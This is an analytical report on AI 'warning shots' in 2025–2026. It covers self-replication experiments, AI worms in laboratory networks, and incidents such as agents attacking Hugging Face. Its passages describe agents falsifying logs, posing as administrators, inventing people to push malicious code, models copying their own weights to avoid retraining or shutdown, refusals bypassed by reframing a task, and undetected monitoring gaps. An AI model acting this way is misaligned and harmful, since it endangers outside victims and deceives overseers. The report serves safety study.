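The formula's biggest weakness is that it treats attempts as independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board. If a thousand agents follow one plan, they make one attempt, so having many agents doesn't guarantee many failures to learn from.

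Detection may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that monitors catch every failure and a 50% chance that they miss every one because of a shared blind spot. The average of d is still 0.5, but with p at 0.1, the chance of a warning falls from 82% to 45%. Developers who use similar monitoring tools could all have the same blind spot.

The model also keeps p constant, but later systems will probably be more capable. If p rises by 20 percentage points with each attempt, from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of a warning falls from 82% to 65% when d is 0.5, and from 31% to 9% when d is 0.05. A system that is better at seizing control is probably also better at hiding its failures, so d may fall as p rises, although a large failed attack would be hard to miss.

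Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. It counts only attempts to escape human control permanently, but an AI that steals money for some smaller purpose may also alarm people. Developers might find evidence of a plot before any attempt. And some dangerous systems may never try anything, so they would cause neither a warning nor a disaster.

### Telling clumsy systems from patient ones

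Nobody can measure p directly, but researchers can look for behaviour that would make it high or low. They could give a model many chances to break a rule and vary the apparent chance of getting caught. If the model breaks the rule just as often under close supervision, it is bad at avoiding detection, and others like it will probably produce visible failures. If it breaks the rule only when detection seems unlikely, the fear of a treacherous turn becomes more credible. Large jumps in ability between one model and the next would also support the pessimists' view.

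Developers could estimate d by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team has found two thirds of the second team's incidents, which suggests that its 20 are about two thirds of all incidents. The total would then be about 30, of which the two teams together have found 25. This estimate will be too optimistic if some incidents are hard for both teams to find, such as those a capable system had hidden.

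A year with fewer incidents would by itself be weak evidence that models had become safer, because they might instead have become better at avoiding detection. Researchers could tell which had happened only with evidence that does not depend on a model's outward behaviour, such as signs of its intentions in its internal activity.

### The misbehaviour of 2025 and 2026

AI systems have shown visible signs of trouble before becoming strong enough to defeat everyone, so the strong claim that they would show none is now clearly wrong. By August 2025 models had cheated at coding tasks, and in laboratory tests some had tried to blackmail their operators or escape. METR later documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents harmed an outside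 company without any person telling them to.

Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that people would argue about the signs, looks much better. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the July attack "clear evidence" that nobody knows how to build such agents fully safely. A week later, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Klonick denied that the lesson was about AI going rogue and warned that self-serving hype was leading regulators to the wrong remedies.

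The incidents are also consistent with much of Bostrom's argument, since he expected accidents before the treacherous turn. But he imagined that they would become less serious as AI improved, and in July a more capable model did more harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model. This gives anyone who had concluded that smarter AI is safer a good reason to doubt it.

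How much the incidents should make us expect further warnings depends on what the systems were trying to do. In the simple model with d at 0.5, a noticed failure comes first 82% of the time if systems are clumsy (p = 0.1) and 5% of the time if they are patient (p = 0.9). Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then saw a failed takeover, should become about 94% confident that systems are clumsy. But the agents in July were trying to steal the answers to a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy researcher Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is working to evade human control. Both clumsy and patient systems could cheat in this way. If clumsy systems had a 90% chance of doing so and patient ones had a 60% chance, seeing it should raise that person's confidence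 that systems are clumsy only from 50% to 60%.

There is also evidence that d is lower than one would hope. OpenAI seems not to have learned that its own models were responsible until several days after Hugging Face reported the break-in, and Astral Codex Ten asks how many similar cases nobody has noticed. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, a model came across the answers to a test it was taking, and researchers reading its internal activity found it planning to cover its tracks.

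Developers may unintentionally make later warnings rarer. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, then redesigned the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. If retraining removes the clumsy failures but leaves some hidden ones, the remaining failures will be harder to notice. The person who told Kokotajlo to expect plenty of visible failures also thought the danger was most likely to develop this way, with developers gradually eliminating other failures until only those of patient, treacherous AI systems were left.

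A clearer warning is still possible. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model in an unmistakable attempt to defeat security and escape would be convincing enough, though it adds that a model capable of this might already have caused some other catastrophe. Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack for METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

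## Can AI systems copy themselves across networks in tests?

Researchers have spent several years testing whether AI systems can copy themselves, and by October 2026 several models had done so in laboratory networks, with varying amounts of help. Discovering an AI system copying itself onto strangers' computers would be a much clearer warning than the theft of some test answers, but the system would also be harder to stop. An operator can switch off a system in one data centre, but if it has spread, people have to find every copy.

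### What copying requires

An AI system that copies itself has to rent or break into a machine, move its parameters there (more than 100 gigabytes for some models in these tests) and get the model running on whatever hardware it finds. The copy must then stay in place when the machine restarts or the owner tries to remove it. To keep spreading, each copy must repeat the process.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built *RepliBench* (2025) around these steps at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Each of its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, covers one part of the process. They found that five frontier models of the time posed no credible threat, though they completed many of the parts. AISI reported that models were good at obtaining compute, including navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to install copies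 and keep access to machines. In 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten tries, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

A model that does well on each part of replication may still fail to replicate from start to finish. If it had an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps, it would complete all ten only 11% of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again. AISI did not claim that a model able to do every part could complete the whole process. Its 2025 results are now mostly of historical interest because models have improved quickly. Air and colleagues note that success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

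### Copying to a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole self-replication process at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They used 32 open-weight models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. They mostly left out closed models because developers keep those models' parameters on their own servers, so a "copy" would still depend on the developer's computers.

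Each model could type commands into a computer and see the results. The researchers told it to replicate itself, without explaining how, and gave it ten trials. It had to copy itself into a container it could already access, which is a walled-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. A trial succeeded only if the new copy ran independently and answered queries. Eleven of the 32 models managed this. Success rose with size, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Some models also did things the researchers had not expected, such as shutting down other programs that got in their way.

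OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models on parts of the self-copying process and reported that the models could do few of the important parts. Pan and colleagues suspected that the software around the model explained much of the difference in results. They had built their software to make the model explain its situation, identify what was missing and plan three steps ahead. The models in the Fudan tests also had an easier start, because they did not have to find a machine or break into it.

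The Fudan result fell short of what many safety researchers feared, a system that could keep itself running without human control. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the work, concluded that it did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication. The post still accepted that the models had copied themselves and adapted to errors, and suggested that researchers stop looking for a single red line. A model might be able to copy itself to an unprotected machine long before it could survive on one defended against it.

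### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published tests that added a break-in. They set up a server hosting a website with one simple security flaw. They then told an AI agent to break in, find login details and install a working model on the server. A run succeeded if the installed model answered questions.

The most striking result came from testing three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus against the same server. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

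| Model and release date | Runs | Took full control of the server | Copied the model file | Installed a working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Each model had only 36 runs, but the improvement is too large to be chance. The true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

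Even the oldest version broke in every time, so the rise from 6% to 81% came from the newer models' greater skill at moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run, not from better hacking. That is still a real improvement, because models had struggled with these steps in RepliBench. OpenAI's models improved too, from no successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4.

However, none of these closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI copied itself. The agents instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The test therefore measured whether Claude could break into a server and set up another company's model there. To copy itself, Claude would first have had to steal its own parameters from Anthropic.

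The open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%), and the newer and much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%), using a single AI chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. If refusals count as failures, these rates fall to 7% and 27%. Air and colleagues found that the models refused inconsistently, and that presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get around the refusals.

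The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each machine had a different flaw, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. They stopped the test while the last copy was still working.

One successful chain shows that this is possible, but most attempts failed in repeated tests with the larger Qwen model. The success rate was 19% for the first jump, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three jumps (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). A real worm would probably try many machines at each stage, so its chances would depend on how many suitable ones it could find.

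Palisade told the agent which server to attack, so its test did not show whether the agent could find one itself. Every server had chips powerful enough to run the model, and none had a firewall or any system for detecting intruders. The login details were also in places where real websites rarely keep them. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

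### A worm in a simulated company

A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI worm that had to find its own targets. The team simulated a company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and smart devices. Each had at least one weakness common in real companies, such as outdated software or a default password. The researchers released the worm on one additional machine and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

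On average, the worm took control of 23 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single AI chip, so no company could have stopped it by closing an account.

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and people can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. The Toronto worm examined each machine and devised an attack for it. The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using published descriptions of the flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. An organisation that waited months to install a security update would therefore be exposed to this kind of worm soon after the flaw became public.

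Much of the worm's ability came from the software that a skilled team of researchers wrote around a small model. Small models repeat failed attacks and lose track of passwords they have found and which machine they are using. The software broke the work into small steps, kept notes, discarded plans that had failed and supplied technical information when the model needed it. The model also made frequent errors when installing copies, so the researchers built tools that did most of the installation. With those tools, 88% of successful break-ins led to a new copy.

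The researchers describe the worm as self-sustaining, but they tested the parts of that claim separately. In the seven-day runs, most of the 33 machines were too weak to run the model, so the copies on them sent their questions to a shared pool of chips that the researchers supplied. In a separate test on machines with their own AI chips, the worm installed its model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool did not increase the number of machines the worm reached, because a real worm could also use chips it had captured earlier. They accept that the pool may have made the worm spread faster.

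Even with this help, the worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. On their website, Guan and colleagues describe the network as a worst case because every machine could reach every other. Many companies divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily enter another, and even basic divisions would have limited the worm's spread substantially. The machines also had no antivirus software, and no security team was looking for the worm. But the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, which a criminal would probably have added.

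Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own program after an attack or copying attempt failed. It could have altered any safeguard within its reach in the same way, so the researchers used controls outside the virtual machines to keep it isolated.

### Household devices

A worm that needs a powerful AI chip can run its model on only a small fraction of the world's computers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether cheap devices could run a worm's model instead. They work at Anthropic, which published the research in October 2026. Based on several separate experiments and a forecast, they concluded that small models might be only months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

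In one experiment, researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second (华尔街见闻, 2026, *Claude团队又搞事*), which is roughly a thousand words an hour. The researchers set this up themselves, so the experiment tested whether the boxes could host a model but didn't test whether a model could spread to them.

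Zhou and Freeman also considered what a large outbreak could do with such devices. Criminals had already hijacked more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers, in a network called Kimwolf. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Together, the copies would produce only about as much output as 40 H100 chips. An outbreak on this scale would be very hard to remove, but it would have little computing power compared with an AI company.

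In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters installed a different small model on eight of the nine types of hardware it tried. Ordinary malware usually fails on a device its author did not plan for, but an AI model can read the error messages and try something else.

The researchers then tested the whole process on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They planted a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. 华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller open-weight models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

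GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on the devices. Switching off that server would have ended the spread, because small models could not yet manage the whole process. The devices also accepted connections without a password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, says the researchers had removed some security steps to simplify the tests.

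Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that worms carrying such models may be possible soon afterwards. They also found that small models could already do better when each model left notes about its mistakes for the next. Success at installing a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no further training. Advice from a much stronger Claude model did not help, because the small model failed to identify what to ask.

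A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still be limited by the speed of a TV box, which is 0.39 tokens a second. If infecting each new device took 300 calls to the model, at 200 tokens per call, generating the text would take about 43 hours. That fits the researchers' estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days. If the number doubled every three days, it would grow from one to two million in about nine weeks, provided nobody removed any infections and the worm kept finding new devices.

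### Are the tests too easy?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, called the Anthropic experiment "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes his objections that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Kurtzer thought the experiment did not support its headline even with these advantages. Similar objections could apply to the other studies, to varying degrees.

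| Study | Did researchers tell it to copy or spread? | How did it get in? | Were there active defences? | What did it install? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | Yes, in the main test | It already had access | No | Itself |
| Palisade, open-weight models | Yes | Broke in through a simple flaw | No | Itself |
| Palisade, closed models | Yes | Broke in through a simple flaw | No | Another company's model |
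| Toronto | Yes | Broke in through varied flaws | No | Its program, and its own model in a separate test |
| Anthropic | Yes | The machines were open | No | A smaller model |

Kurtzer is right that researchers told the systems to spread. This is a serious objection if the fear is that an AI will escape on its own initiative, but it matters much less if the fear is that a criminal will release a worm, since a criminal would give the same instruction. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts discussing the Palisade study thought it was too soon to panic and worried more about what people might do with such systems. One of them, Casanova-Mazet, said the new finding was the speed of improvement.

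The open machines are a weakness of the Anthropic test, but the assumption is not absurd, because many cheap devices are badly protected. Kimwolf could not have grown so large otherwise. The Palisade and Toronto systems also had to break in, so open machines cannot explain their success. A more important weakness is that none of the studies included defenders trying to stop the spread. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, on the Toronto worm, reported that not all experts saw a reason to panic.

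Kurtzer's complaint about the launching software also applies to the Toronto worm, since its makers built the tools that installed the copies. It applies less to Palisade's chain across three continents, in which each copy launched the next. The agents there used general-purpose programs that anyone can download to run AI on a computer.

Kurtzer is more convincing so far on the central claim about household devices. Nobody has shown a model small enough for a TV box finding another device, installing itself and continuing without help. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that small models cannot yet do this, so their warning depends on the forecast. But this experiment's weaknesses are not a good reason to dismiss self-replication altogether, because a 27-billion-parameter model had already copied itself from server to server in May, on hardware that a small criminal group could afford.

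### Would a model copy itself without instructions?

Models that can replicate pose a different danger if they do so without being asked. Air and colleagues measured only ability, but they report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on the tasks rose. This is reassuring, but rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If a model made no attempts in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 attempts in a million uses. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the test.

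Other researchers have seen models copy themselves, or try to, under particular conditions. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In a 2025 study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had control of a group of computers. Pan and colleagues at Fudan also tested a scenario in which a model, while working on something unrelated, discovered that people intended to shut it down. The model sometimes copied itself elsewhere without being told to.

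These experiments show that certain situations can prompt a model to copy itself. They can't show how often such situations arise in ordinary use, because the researchers created the situations to see what would happen. A model that copies itself to keep a service running may also not have escape as a goal. It might stop as soon as someone told it to, whereas a system with a lasting aim of its own would have a reason to hide.

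Air and colleagues think that current models may have no persistent motive to replicate, but that future training could create one. Developers increasingly reward models for completing long tasks, and a model is more likely to finish if it keeps running and has plenty of compute. The argument is plausible, but such models would not necessarily all learn to value their own survival. Developers could also reward models for stopping when asked, and models trained this way might do long tasks without resisting shutdown.

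Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped treating the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger precautions. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. A 2024 revision made this ability only a checkpoint, and a 2026 revision removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI also moved replication to a category that does not affect whether it releases a model. A model's score on a test like Palisade's could therefore rise from 6% to 81% without that alone triggering either company's rules.

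### Would the copies survive?

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before someone removes it, which is also the condition for an infectious disease to spread. For a worm, that average is s × f × a × T, where s is the chance that an attempt on a suitable machine succeeds, f is the fraction of machines tried that are suitable, a is the number of attempts a copy makes each day, and T is the number of days it lasts.

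The Palisade results for the smaller Qwen model put s at roughly one third. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy might make 24 attempts a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intruder. If every machine were suitable, as in the laboratory, each copy would make about 80 others (⅓ × 24 × 10) in that time. The worm would spread as long as more than one in 80 of the machines it tried was both vulnerable and powerful enough. If defenders removed each copy within a day, more than one in eight would have to be suitable.

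These thresholds are only illustrative. A worm might be able to reject an unsuitable machine in seconds and so try far more machines. But better-protected machines would also lower s, and one detected copy could lead investigators to the rest. In the laboratory studies, f was fixed at or near 1 and the researchers largely chose T, so the studies provide little evidence about the two numbers that would matter most in a real outbreak.

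Self-copying could be fairly easy to detect in some places and difficult in others. Copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 gigabytes, and a TV box that suddenly sent even a few gigabytes to its neighbours would look odd to an internet provider. But at an AI company, large model files move between machines all the time. The Palisade agents used several methods to transfer the files and configured each copy differently, so defenders could not rely on one recognisable pattern. The Toronto worm left consistent traces that security software could look for, but its makers expect that someone could use the same abilities to avoid detection.

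Researchers can measure how well the worm survives without releasing it onto the internet. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their simulated company network and let vetted researchers apply to use the worm. Other researchers could then add antivirus software, divide the network into sections and have a security team search for copies.

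## What near misses have happened outside the laboratory?

Self-spreading software did billions of dollars of damage before anyone put AI in it. Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, are a benchmark for the AI incidents of 2026, which did far less harm. In most of the AI incidents, however, nobody had told the system to attack its victims.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry worm began spreading in May 2017, encrypting the files on every computer it reached and demanding a ransom. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. A month later, Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine. It destroyed data outright and crippled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance nonprofit, put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry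 and $10 billion for NotPetya.

Both worms used attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked in April by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had published a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it, so the worms could spread even though, unlike the Toronto worm, they could not devise new attacks.

WannaCry and NotPetya could have done much more damage. About seven hours into the WannaCry attack, a security researcher triggered an accidental kill switch in its code without knowing what it would do. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it spread well beyond. Halstead and Righetti estimate that with modest changes to the code, attacks like these could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry was a disaster, but it was also a near miss for something perhaps a hundred times worse.

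### How AI could bring back the lone worm-writer

The GovAI report is about people who use AI to build an ordinary worm, which need not contain an AI model. The hardest step is finding what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives the attacker a high level of control without the victim clicking on anything. Between 1998 and 2005, lone hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. If AI could supply elite exploits, many more people could launch a worm.

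Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk from how many attackers could launch such a worm, how many would be willing to, and how much damage it would do. They also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and people with excellent forecasting records. The respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the second scenario, anyone could download the AI, and it had no safeguards.

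In that scenario, the respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their estimates of average yearly damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The three-part calculation, which counts only the first major attack of the year, gave an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion. For example, if the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack rose from 5% to 15%, the average yearly loss would rise by $1 billion.

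These figures are rough. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they had read an early version of the report, so their agreement only weakly supports its findings. They disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable moderately skilled hackers were.

The survey also ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos models made AI much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. The median expert had expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late. They did not consider the threshold met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would meet it. Most respondents thought safeguards, or a four-month head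 start for defenders, would reduce the risk, though they disagreed about how much.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. Its AI-based monitoring had flagged the intrusion. When the company tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

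Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been looking for help with a hacking test.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and accessing the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents took down a shared internal service. The security team repaired it and unknowingly wiped the message board. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the earlier team had seen, and testing resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

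METR, which sent investigators to OpenAI, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The attack at first looked like an attempt to steal test answers, but the agents had already worked out how to generate those. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

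About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some agents declined to take part, and one noted in its reasoning that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Others looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they may have missed other falsifications.

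The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it hosts for the public. An intruder who wanted to do damage might have done far more with the same access, because many people download software from the site. The attack was therefore a near miss, and the agents' narrow aim probably limited the harm as much as anyone's defences did.

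### Tests that reached real companies and people

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases were in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

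Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, the internet was available. The three models involved behaved differently when they found evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as a fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data.
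- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public site. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then talked itself into believing that everything was simulated. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the site removed it about an hour later, and one of them belonged to a security company whose login details Claude then used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

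Anthropic takes some comfort from the newest model having behaved best, but admits that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

Britain's AISI reported a further case on 4 August. In its *Incident Report*, AISI says it tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to persuade a volunteer to approve malicious code for a public software project. When somebody questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

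Models misbehaved in 8% of AISI's runs but in only about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AISI's comes from a single challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, while Anthropic searched many different tests. But they suggest that how often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the situations people put it in, and that even a very rare behaviour will appear if a company runs enough tests.

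### Incidents that took months to come out

In September the public learned that, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it to exchange messages about their tasks, and from 26 May some of them posed as the site's administrator. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages and found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

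OpenAI had known about the wiki but had not told the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had historically treated such misbehaviour as a research question and described it in research publications. That may have been reasonable when misbehaving models affected only laboratory tests, but it left outsiders unaware of a warning sign that had appeared weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

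The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November.

The next case became public much faster, as OpenAI published an account within five days. On 20 September, an agent in training got onto the internet and began questioning another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI's detection had improved greatly since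 May, but its ability to stop an agent had not improved as much.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Meta and other organisations have disclosed models cheating on hacking tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). A company that searches harder and publishes more will have a longer list, so OpenAI's larger number does not by itself mean that its models behave worse.

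### Attacks that people directed

Criminals and spies have also used AI agents in operations where no agent escaped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated much of the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen.

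One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could recognise its malware. If one could, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces people to build new ones, but in this case AI did much of the rebuilding.

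In another case, suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login credentials, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

Anthropic can observe only the attackers who use its models, and it chose these cases because they were notable. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a broader view in November, reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

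These operations differ from a worm. The Russian group spread its malware through deceptive emails, fake updates and hacked hotel wifi, and people kept adjusting the system that ran the campaign. An AI worm like the one in the Toronto experiment would choose its own targets and keep spreading without its makers' help. Investigators might struggle to tell that AI had helped create a worm of the kind GovAI studied, because AI could find the flaw and write the code but play no role in the attack itself.

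### How the incidents compare

In the table, "not reported" means that the published accounts do not mention something, which is weaker than evidence that it did not happen.

| Incident | Who or what started it | Did it copy itself? | Did it improve itself? | How people caught it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry and NotPetya (2017) | State hackers | Yes | No | Victims' computers stopped working | Hours |
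| Anthropic's tests (from April 2026) | Hacking exercises that reached real companies | No | Not reported | Anthropic searched old records | Three to four months for the earliest |
| German wiki (May) | OpenAI agents working on set tasks | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI staff knew first; outsiders later rebuilt the pages | More than three months |
| Medicare portal (June) | An OpenAI agent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About three months before the government knew |
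| Hugging Face (July) | A hacking test; the agents chose the victim | Not reported | Not reported | The victim's AI monitoring, then OpenAI's own alarm | Five days, or ten for OpenAI's role |
| AISI's tests | A hacking test with internet access | Not reported | Not reported | AISI's security alert | Disclosed on 4 August |
| Agent online (20 September) | An OpenAI training run | Not reported | Not reported | Automatic alert | Five days |
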